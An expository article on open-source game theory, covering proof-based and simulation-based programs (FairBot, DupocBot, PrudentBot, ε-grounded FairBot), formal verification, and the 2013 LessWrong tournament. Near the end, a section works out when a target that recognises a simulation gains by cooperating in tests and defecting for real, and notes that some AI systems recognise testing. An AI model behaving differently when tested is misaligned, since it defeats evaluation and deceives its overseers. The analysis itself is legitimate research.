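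1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA then also proves "if Ψ has a proof, then C", because this is equivalent to Ψ. PA can check the proof of Ψ as well, so it proves that Ψ has a proof. Combining the two gives a proof of C.
2. By FairBot's code, a proof of C makes C true. So if Ψ has a proof, then C.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is equivalent to Ψ. PA can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so the first two steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
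4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives C.

Neither program has to move first, and the argument never assumes that they will cooperate.

A similar argument doesn't show that two FairBots defect, because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and defects only by default. Critch and colleagues reverse this in CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof, within its budget, that its opponent will defect. A proof that CupodBot defects against itself would cause it to defect, so with a large enough budget two CupodBots prove that they will defect, and then do. Although CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, two of them earn only 1 each in this case, while two DupocBots with large enough budgets earn 3 each.

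The two FairBots can cooperate even if their source code differs. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the two programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Together these imply that if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves both. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it still works if a player adds comments or writes the program in another language. Barasz and colleagues show that it can work even when the two FairBots use different proof systems.

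### Proofs that fit within a budget

Löb's original theorem does not limit the length of the proof, so it does not show that DupocBot will find one within its budget, k. Raising k does not obviously help, because k is part of DupocBot's code, and changing it changes the statement that DupocBot has to prove.

Critch solved this with a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with itself". Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

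The proof fits within the budget k once k is large enough, because one general argument of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular budget mainly requires writing out k. Writing a billion takes ten digits, and a budget a thousand times larger takes only three more, so the budget grows much faster than the proof. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

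Critch also proved that two differently written programs with different budgets will cooperate if both budgets are large enough. The result requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and to search through longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Oesterheld later compared four kinds of program, three based on proof and one on simulation, that earlier researchers had designed to cooperate more robustly than CliqueBot. With suitable settings, they cooperate in every pairing. None of them cooperates with CliqueBot, which defects against anything but a copy of itself.

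A program can also prove that an opponent that acts at random has at least a certain probability of cooperating, though not what the opponent will choose. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two such programs have large budgets and q is 0.9, they both cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent if their random draws are independent.

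Critch sees cooperation between FairBots as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither answer affects the other, so a causal argument seems to favour printing "defect". But no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it, because the FairBot would then have proved something false. The situation resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor that cannot be wrong. A causal decision theorist can reply, as with CliqueBot, that the decision that matters is which program to submit.

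### PrudentBot and the need for a stronger proof system

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could safely have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They argue that many things could play the part of CooperateBot in a suitably described Prisoner's Dilemma, including a cold virus, whose not mutating into something worse would count as cooperation, and that nobody feels obliged to cooperate with such things in return.

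They designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The table gives the outcome of each pairing when proof length is unlimited, with the row program's action first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

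| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger proof system than PA. Suppose PrudentBot's opponent is FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires proving that PA is consistent.

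PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This follows from Löb's theorem when C is the statement 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 has a proof in PA, then 0 = 1" means that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove it, PA would also prove 0 = 1. PrudentBot therefore uses PA for its first test and PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, for its second. If it used PA for both tests, it could not cooperate even with itself.

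No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly slow-moving versions of FairBot. They report that any program of the same general type as FairBot and PrudentBot that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the slowest of them.

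### Correct proofs and missed cooperators

As a predictor, DupocBot can make only one kind of mistake, which is to forecast defection when its opponent will cooperate. An opponent always cooperates if DupocBot finds a proof that it will, but when DupocBot finds no proof, it defects as though it had forecast defection. Its hit rate among opponents that defect is therefore 100 per cent, and its informedness is the share of cooperators whose cooperation it can prove within its budget.

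Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out many such cases. They specified a proof system based on PA and formalized the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language-model agents wrote most of the code over about two months. Nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning, because the kernel would reject an invalid proof. The researchers still had to make sure that the definitions meant what they intended, and they list ten definitions that all the results depend on.

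Checking the proofs by computer is useful because reasoning by hand about self-referring programs is error-prone. For example, Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if this program cooperates, its opponent defects", and stated in an exercise marked as easy that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough budget it defects against every opponent. A proof of the conditional would make the program defect, which would make the "if" part false and the conditional true. Because a proof of the conditional would make it true, such a proof exists by Löb's theorem.

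The formalization also settles, for this proof system, what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are identical except that the words "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, which suggests they should take opposite actions. But Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument, because exchanging the actions in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so one program might find a proof when the other didn't.

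Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It has a symbol for each action and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging the actions turns any such proof into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. The two searches therefore succeed or fail together.
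2. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
3. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the usual payoffs, the player who submitted DupocBot gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each program has the other's complete source code but fails to prove a true statement about what the other will do. This happens whenever the two programs have equal budgets.

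### When a proof depends on a failed search

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs if each program also plays against itself. They determined the outcome for 69 pairs and left nine open. In the open cases, one program cooperates only because a search for a proof has failed, and its opponent would have to prove that the search fails.

Anybody can repeat a failed proof search to confirm that it failed, but a proof that did the same would have to cover every string of up to k characters, which would make it far longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a proof short enough to fit within the same budget does not always exist. AntiBot searches, with a budget of k, for a proof that it will defect when it plays against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

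AntiBot cannot find a proof that it defects, because finding one would make it cooperate, and a sound system cannot prove something false. Its search therefore fails and it defects. Because the search covered every proof of at most k characters, no proof that short shows that AntiBot defects. So when a search with budget k fails, there is not always a proof of at most k characters showing what the program then does by default.

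The AntiBot argument shows only that proving a search fails can require a larger budget than the search itself. It does not establish the budget needed in any of the nine open cases. One of these is DupocBot against DBot, a program that runs its opponent's code to check whether the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and defects if so. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove this, DupocBot has to prove that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. If that proof fits within DupocBot's budget, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects while DBot cooperates.

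Whether the proof fits within the length limit is related to an open problem in logic. If the system had a short proof of a contradiction, it could also give a short proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no proof of up to k characters concludes that DefectBot cooperates is therefore close to showing that no proof of that length reaches a contradiction. The system can prove the absence of such a contradiction for each particular length n, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Logicians know that the shortest proof of this absence must have at least n^ε characters for some ε above zero. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has established whether about n characters would be enough, a question they call the bounded consistency problem.

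The same problem affects PrudentBot. When there is no limit on proof length, PrudentBot can use PA+1 to establish that a search in PA fails. Duclaux and colleagues also define a version in which both tests have the same budget. When this version plays against itself or DupocBot, both programs cooperate if proofs of this uncertain length fit within the budget, and otherwise both defect. DupocBot avoids this problem against itself because the proof of mutual cooperation doesn't require any search to fail.

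We can use these results to score DupocBot as a predictor of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' main analysis, assuming equal and sufficiently large budgets.

| Opponent | Action against DupocBot | Does DupocBot prove cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Yes |
| TitForTatBot (does to its opponent what the opponent does to CooperateBot) | Cooperates | Yes |
| DupocBot | Cooperates | Yes |
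| CupodBot | Cooperates | No |
| DBot | Cooperates | Open |
| EBot (applies a stricter version of DBot's test) | Cooperates | Open |
| DefectBot | Defects | No |
| OBot (cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot) | Defects | No |

Six of the eight opponents cooperate. If neither of the open proofs fits within the budget, DupocBot recognises three of the six, so its informedness is 0.5 and its hit rate is 5 out of 8. If both fit, its informedness rises to 0.83 and its hit rate to 7 out of 8. A program that always predicted cooperation and cooperated in response would be right about 6 out of 8, but DefectBot would exploit it.

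Even at the lower figure, DupocBot does well in simulated populations. Duclaux and colleagues started with 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs and let those that earned more than average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in all of them. When they assumed that the open proofs fit, 959 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. DupocBot can therefore sustain cooperation without recognising every cooperator, although the result depends on which programs are in the mixture. In a library of ten that included a program written to defect specifically against DupocBot, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation.

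### The cost of searching

The theorems establish whether a proof exists within the budget, but DupocBot still has to search for one. The simplest search checks all strings in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as the length of the proof grows. Duclaux and colleagues call this search impractical, and they determined how the programs behave by proving theorems about them rather than running them.

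Fortnow's model of program games can be used to estimate how much searching for a proof could reduce the payoffs. Each step a player's program takes multiplies that player's payoff by a factor slightly below 1, and Fortnow suggests about 1 − 10⁻¹². With an alphabet of only four symbols, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of 20 characters. Checking them at one step each would reduce the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to about 1, which is what two programs that defect immediately would get. Any useful proof would be much longer than 20 characters.

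Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded theorem does not require an alphabetical search. If both programs tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. More flexible programs could use the search methods of existing proof software. These shortcuts make the search manageable when designers expect their programs to meet others of a familiar kind, but they help less against an opponent whose code nobody has analysed.

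### Targets that are large neural networks

The programs in these theorems are only a few lines long, and their designers wrote them for others to reason about. Proving anything about a large neural network is much harder because, in place of source code, it has weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and there may be billions of them. The proof that FairBot cooperates with itself relies on one explicit rule in its code, "if there is a proof, cooperate". A network might have learned to behave the same way without any identifiable part of it containing such a rule.

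One can prove what a network does with a particular input by writing down every step of the calculation, but this amounts to running a copy of the network. Such a proof does not give the kind of general rule that Löb's theorem needs, and it cannot be carried out in advance if the input depends on what the predictor itself is going to do.

Critch and colleagues acknowledge that DupocBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify. If it can't analyse an opponent's "spaghetti code", it defects even if the opponent cooperates. Against a population of networks about which it could prove nothing, DupocBot would always defect. Its informedness would be zero, however many of the networks would cooperate, and its hit rate would equal the base rate of defection.

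Critch and colleagues also suggest that similar results could hold without formal logic, for any reasoner that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, represent those derivations, and track how much effort they take. For example, two companies might inspect each other's policies and staff, then each sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement becomes true because each company is ready to cooperate once it is convinced that the other will. The target would still have to be open to inspection, and the companies would lose the guarantee that a sound proof provides, because an inspection can be mistaken.

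Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their "toy programs" and large networks. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, to help close it. Such work could reveal regularities that another agent might use to predict the network, but a regularity that holds in every tested case is weaker than a proof.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by having a short program make the final choice and using the network only for other tasks. An opponent could then prove facts about the short program, as long as the program's choice did not depend on the network's output. The opponent would also need assurance that the program it had read was the one that would run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting.

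## Predicting an agent by running a copy of it

A predictor that has the target's source code can run it instead of proving anything about it. This works even on a target that nobody can analyse, such as a large neural network, because the predictor needs only the target's answer. In a program game, the simplest program of this kind runs its opponent, gives it the program's own source code to read, and copies whatever the opponent does.

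The method works well if only one player uses it. If Column submits such a program and Row knows this when writing hers, Row does best by cooperating. But if both players submit the copying program, neither program finishes. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on without end, and no run can return an answer until the one inside it does.

### Cooperating without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses a random draw to keep programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its choice.

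Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Row's program has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs Column's program, which also has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once, and so on. The chance that the chain continues past n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5 per cent for 50 runs and less than 0.003 per cent for 100. For any ε above zero, (1 − ε)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability one. Its average length, counting the first run, is 1/ε, or ten runs here. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that answer, so both programs always cooperate.

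Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random draw corresponds to the first round. The same method can turn any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move into an equally exploitable program, including in other two-player games. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) points out that this leaves out strategies that also depend on the player's own last move, such as repeating a move that worked and switching after one that didn't.

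### How small ε must be

A larger ε shortens the chain but raises the payoff from defecting. With the usual payoffs, a program that always defects against ε-grounded FairBot gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. Cooperating earns 3, so constant defection does no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose Row's program defects with probability x each time it runs. Column's program defects only if it runs Row's program and that run happens to defect, which has probability (1 − ε)x. The simulated move and Row's real move are separate random draws, so Row's program can defect in the match after cooperating in the simulation. Adding up the four possible outcomes gives Row an average payoff of

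3 + (2 − 3(1 − ε))x − (1 − ε)x².

For small x, the last term is negligible. In the middle term, the 2 that Row gains by defecting against a cooperator is offset by the 3 she loses when Column's program defects and hers cooperates. This term is positive when 1 − ε is below 2/3, and Row can then gain by defecting occasionally. To prevent this, ε must be at most 1/3, in which case no choice of x gives Row more than 3. At ε = 0.4, a program that always defects averages 2.6, but one that defects one time in six averages 3.02.

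For other payoffs, ε must be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) to deter occasional defection and at most (R − P)/(T − P) to deter constant defection. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and gives a limit of 2/3. Both formulas give 2/3 for those payoffs, so the example doesn't show that the two limits can differ.

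Against opponents that always make the same choice, ε-grounded FairBot has an informedness of 1 − ε. It always cooperates with cooperators, and it cooperates with defectors only when it doesn't simulate its opponent, which happens with probability ε. Its average payoff against a program that always defects is therefore 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 that DupocBot gets by cooperating only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

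### Wasted runs and unconditional cooperators

Filan objects that long chains are wasteful. Halving ε doubles the average number of runs, although the answer is the same every time. Oesterheld replies that a compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, could recognise two such programs and draw the length of the chain at random without doing the runs. It could even work out directly that both will cooperate.

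Filan dislikes that the program, like FairBot, does not exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is safe. A player might choose at random between submitting CooperateBot and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that defects against CooperateBot then gains if the player submitted CooperateBot, but loses the opponent's cooperation if the player submitted the other program. Oesterheld thinks this is a reason for caution when a specialist wrote the opponent, but not in a tournament where many entrants have thought about the game for ten minutes.

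ε-grounded FairBot can also cooperate with the proof-based programs in Oesterheld's comparison. DupocBot can prove from the code that if it cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot will too, and mutual cooperation then follows by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs a small change, because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a set probability. The two programs cooperate if that probability is no higher than 1 − ε.

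### Games with three players

With three players, a program that looks at its two opponents must run both of them. Each run therefore starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. When ε is below 1/2, this average is more than one, so the runs can multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine at ε = 0.1.

A program can avoid this by running only one opponent, chosen at random. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a player punishes everyone by defecting, because it doesn't matter who defected first. It fails when only the player who defected first should be punished. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from that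 player and giving it to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may be cheating or may be responding to a defection by player 3 in a run further down the chain.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04.

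1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Here there are three, so every program is on time step 3.
2. It runs all the programs with the first three numbers removed. The list now starts with 0.04, so these runs are on time step 0 and choose without running anything.
3. It then runs them with two numbers removed, and finally with one removed. These runs are on time steps 1 and 2, and each has the moves from the earlier steps to react to.
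4. The program now has a record of three simulated rounds, which shows who defected first, and it chooses its own move.

Every run is on an earlier time step than the program that started it, so the process always ends once the list contains a number below ε. If results aren't stored, the same runs are repeated so often that the average running time is infinite for small ε. Each time step has only as many different runs as there are players, so a program that stores their results has a finite average running time.

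With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem without depending on the exact text of the code. They can also sustain payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

### What private randomness cannot achieve

If each program has its own list of random numbers, the programs are usually on different time steps, and one may detect a defection that another misses. Cooper and colleagues show why this matters with an example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, they get 10 each. If any defect, up to two defectors, chosen in numerical order, get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 each, whatever the third does.

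Defecting in return does not hurt pirate 1 or pirate 2, who keep their 14. The only effective punishment is for both of the other pirates to hire a lawyer, so both have to detect the defection. They can do this if they have shared random numbers, and 10 each is then an equilibrium. A proof by contradiction shows that, without shared random numbers, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain 10 each, provided that they can't punish an opponent by refusing to finish.

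1. Take the latest time step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, say step 5. Suppose she defects whenever she reaches it. Unless the others hire lawyers, she averages at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, which is more than 10.
2. A program can react only to defections on earlier steps than its own. Even if pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, deterring pirate 1 requires pirate 2 to reach step 6 with probability at least 3/4.
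3. Pirate 2 could then defect whenever he reaches step 6. By the same reasoning, deterring him requires pirate 1 to reach step 7 with probability at least 3/4.
4. But step 5 was the latest step that she reaches with that probability.

Private random numbers are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action. Player 1's punishment game has this form, and all three players can sustain cooperation in it if ε is below 1/6. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games.

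A program can sometimes do better by running the target more than once. Suppose a sender can keep $3 or send it to a receiver, and sending it doubles it to $6. The receiver then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or keeps all $6. If the sender's program runs the receiver's once and sends the money when that run is fair, a receiver that is greedy one time in four gets the money 75% of the time and keeps an average of $3 when it does. It therefore averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. If the sender's program requires two independent runs to be fair, the same receiver averages only $1.69, and no probability of being greedy earns it more than $2 on average. This works because the receiver's program doesn't run the sender's, so the extra run can't start a growing chain of simulations.

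### Paying to simulate

In many situations, only one agent can run a copy of the other, and doing so has a cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company, Bobble. If Alice trusts the assistant and it cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines the assistant, and neither side gains anything.

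Bobble then shares enough of the code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a test environment and find out what it will do. If she always paid for this, Bobble would never defect, and she would be wasting her money. If she never paid, Bobble would always defect. So in equilibrium, both choose at random.

- Alice must be indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating. Simulating costs $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.
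- Bobble must be indifferent between cooperating, which earns $25,000, and defecting, which earns $150,000 only if Alice trusts blindly. Alice therefore trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000. If the programmer charged less, Bobble would defect less often, but Alice would not simulate more often, because Bobble's payoffs determine how often she does. If the price rose above $20,000, Alice would do better to walk away. At a price of $7,000, there is also a second equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, so the option to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it.

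Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle is lack of trust in the simulated player, meaning that both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if that player could commit to an action first. If simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, such games have a new equilibrium that is better for both. The proof assumes that the simulator would not be indifferent between responses that give the other player different payoffs.

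Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each, and the first then chooses a password to protect the profits. The second could take the profits by guessing the password, but the risk is too great because a wrong guess leads to jail. If the second could easily simulate the first's choice of password, the first would refuse to start the business because the profits would not be safe. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator.

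Even free simulation can harm the player who uses it, as in this game where Row can simulate Column.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column plays left, which is better for her whatever Row does, and Row plays down and gets 2. If Column expects Row to simulate her, she plays right, knowing that Row will respond with up. She then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2. Row would do better if Column were sure that he couldn't predict her.

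Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer later studied a device that simulates all the players together. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the players can observe a simulated version of their interaction, and the simulated players also have such a device with probability 1 − ε. The simulated interactions resemble the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and a full folk theorem holds here too. Separate programs can do roughly the same thing without a central device by using shared random numbers.

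### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen tested such ideas in 2013 with a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. Each of the 21 entries was a program that read its opponent's source code and played every other entry once. A program had ten seconds to choose. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected.

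According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. One commenter then ran the tournament another 100 times and got a different ranking.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Cooperated or defected with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
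| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Cooperated or defected with equal probability | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Copied the opponent's simulated move if the opponent passed an extra check; defected in every original match | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three identical CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The three CooperateBots played identically, but luck made their original scores differ by up to four points. The random programs' success was also partly luck, but they exposed a weakness of simulation too. A program that ran Sy's entry once and used the result as its forecast would be right 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while one that always forecast defection would be right 80 per cent of the time. The simulated move came from a separate random draw, so it carried no information about the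 real move and had an informedness of zero.

Quinn's program, which had the best average in the reruns, exploited opponents that used simulation. Some programs tested their opponents by running them against CooperateBot, and Quinn's cooperated in that test so that they would cooperate with it. If an opponent ran it against any other program, it waited nine seconds. An opponent that ran two such simulations would use up its ten seconds and get 0, while Quinn's program got 1.

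The tournament is weak evidence against simulation in general. About a fifth of the entries played at random, some entrants were new to the programming language, and few programs rewarded an opponent that copied their moves. Selbram had expected many more copying programs and much more mutual cooperation. But the results show that a simulator can fail badly when its opponents are random, slow or written to mislead it. Filan, who took part in a later tournament with short programs and a time limit, found that even simple searches for particular text in the opponent's code were better than nothing.

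### How a copy can differ from the original

Quinn's program succeeded because the copy and the original received different inputs. Running a program against CooperateBot shows what it does against CooperateBot, but it may act differently against the program testing it. For an accurate forecast, the copy needs everything the original's choice depends on, including its memory, the time and the identity of its opponent.

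A simulation can also fail because of the software that runs the copy. An entrant called nshepperd wrote a program that ran opponents with its own version of "eval", the command that executes code. This version lacked an optional setting the standard command has, so the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used "eval".

If the target makes random choices, the copy also needs the same random numbers. Computers usually generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a predictor that knows the seed can reproduce each choice. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice can predict the assistant's exact action in this way. Without the seed, a predictor can still run many copies to estimate the odds of each action, but it can't determine which one the original will choose. A hundred runs of a program that cooperates 80 per cent of the time will typically give an estimate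 within about 4 percentage points of the true rate.

Language models have the same problem when they choose their words at random. A model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a setting called temperature determines how strongly it favours the highest scores. Suppose the model's choice comes down to one token, "cooperate" or "defect", and "cooperate" scores one unit higher. At temperature 1, the model picks "cooperate" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 per cent, and a copy with a different random seed matches the original's choice 61 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model cooperates 88 per cent of the time and the two agree 79 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so an exact copy should always agree.

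Even at temperature zero, though, two runs of the same model can differ because of how computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model computes its scores through billions of such operations, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is processing. The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied, but a model that reasons at length before choosing produces many tokens, and one changed token can redirect the rest of the reasoning. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, an answer of 2,000 tokens would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such change. Whether this affects the final choice depends on how close the decision was.

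Finally, the predictor may have the wrong program. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other party could hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

### When the target can tell that it is a copy

Even a perfect copy is useless to the predictor if the target can tell when it is being simulated. The target can cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. The predictor then forecasts cooperation every time, gets the sucker's payoff of 0, and learns nothing from further runs.

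The target can gain by defecting even if it is unsure whether it is in a simulation or the real game. Suppose it guesses correctly with probability g in either case and plays against a program that copies its simulated move, with ε close to zero. If it defects whenever it thinks the game is real, it defects with probability g in the real game and 1 − g in the simulation. With the usual payoffs, it earns g² + 4g on average. At g = 0.7, that is 3.29, compared with 3 for always cooperating. The target can gain with an even less reliable guess if it defects only a small fraction of the times it thinks the game is real. The ratio of its expected gains to its expected losses is then about 2g to 3(1 − g), so defecting is worthwhile whenever g is above 0.6.

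Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid this problem because a random list looks no different after numbers are removed from its start. A program on time step 3 receives the same kind of list whether it is playing the real game or being run by a program on time step 8, so it can't act differently in the two cases. But a program that can read the clock, or find out which program started it, could use this information to recognise a simulation.

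A realistic test environment is harder to build when the target expects to deal with people, websites and other software, because any missing detail could reveal the simulation. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to get harder as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. Some AI systems already recognise when they are being tested.

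## Predicting an agent from similarity or partial information

If two agents think alike, each can predict the other's decision from its own, even without the other's source code or a copy of the other agent to run.

### One's own choice as a forecast

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter based a theory of cooperation on this idea and called it superrationality. It applies to symmetric games, in which both players have the same options and payoffs. As Fourny (2017) explains in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Hofstadter assumed that if reasoning alone settles what to do, it leads every ideal reasoner to the same answer. Two such players will make the same choice, so they only have to work out which shared choice is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, the best shared choice is cooperation, which gives each player 3, compared with 1 if both defect.

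The players' choices match because both apply the same logic to the same assumptions. They do not have to communicate or influence each other. Nash equilibrium, by contrast, treats the other player's strategy as fixed.

Hofstadter's method does not work if the players have different options, because then they cannot make "the same choice". Fourny extends it to games like this by assuming that each player would correctly predict the other's choice, whatever either of them chose. In this example, Row's payoff is listed first.

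| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is Row's best reply to whatever Column plays, so the only Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, which pays Row 5 and Column 6. Fourny's method eliminates outcomes that a player would refuse. Row can secure 5 by playing bottom and Column can secure 3 by playing right, which rules out every outcome except (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). With only these left, Row can secure 6 by playing top and Column can secure 8 by playing left, so the solution is (6, 8). Row would get 7 by playing bottom against left, but a Column player who foresaw this would not play left. Some games have no such solution. When one exists, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. The method assumes perfect prediction, so it does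 not apply to a player whose forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time.

A causal decision theorist can agree with Hofstadter that two identical reasoners will choose alike. If both reasoners are causal decision theorists, each defects because defection dominates, and each correctly predicts that the other will defect too. They can therefore predict each other perfectly and still both defect. Superrationality also needs the claim that each player, while still reasoning, may treat the choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as their own to make. The causal theorist rejects this claim because one player's choice does not change the other's.

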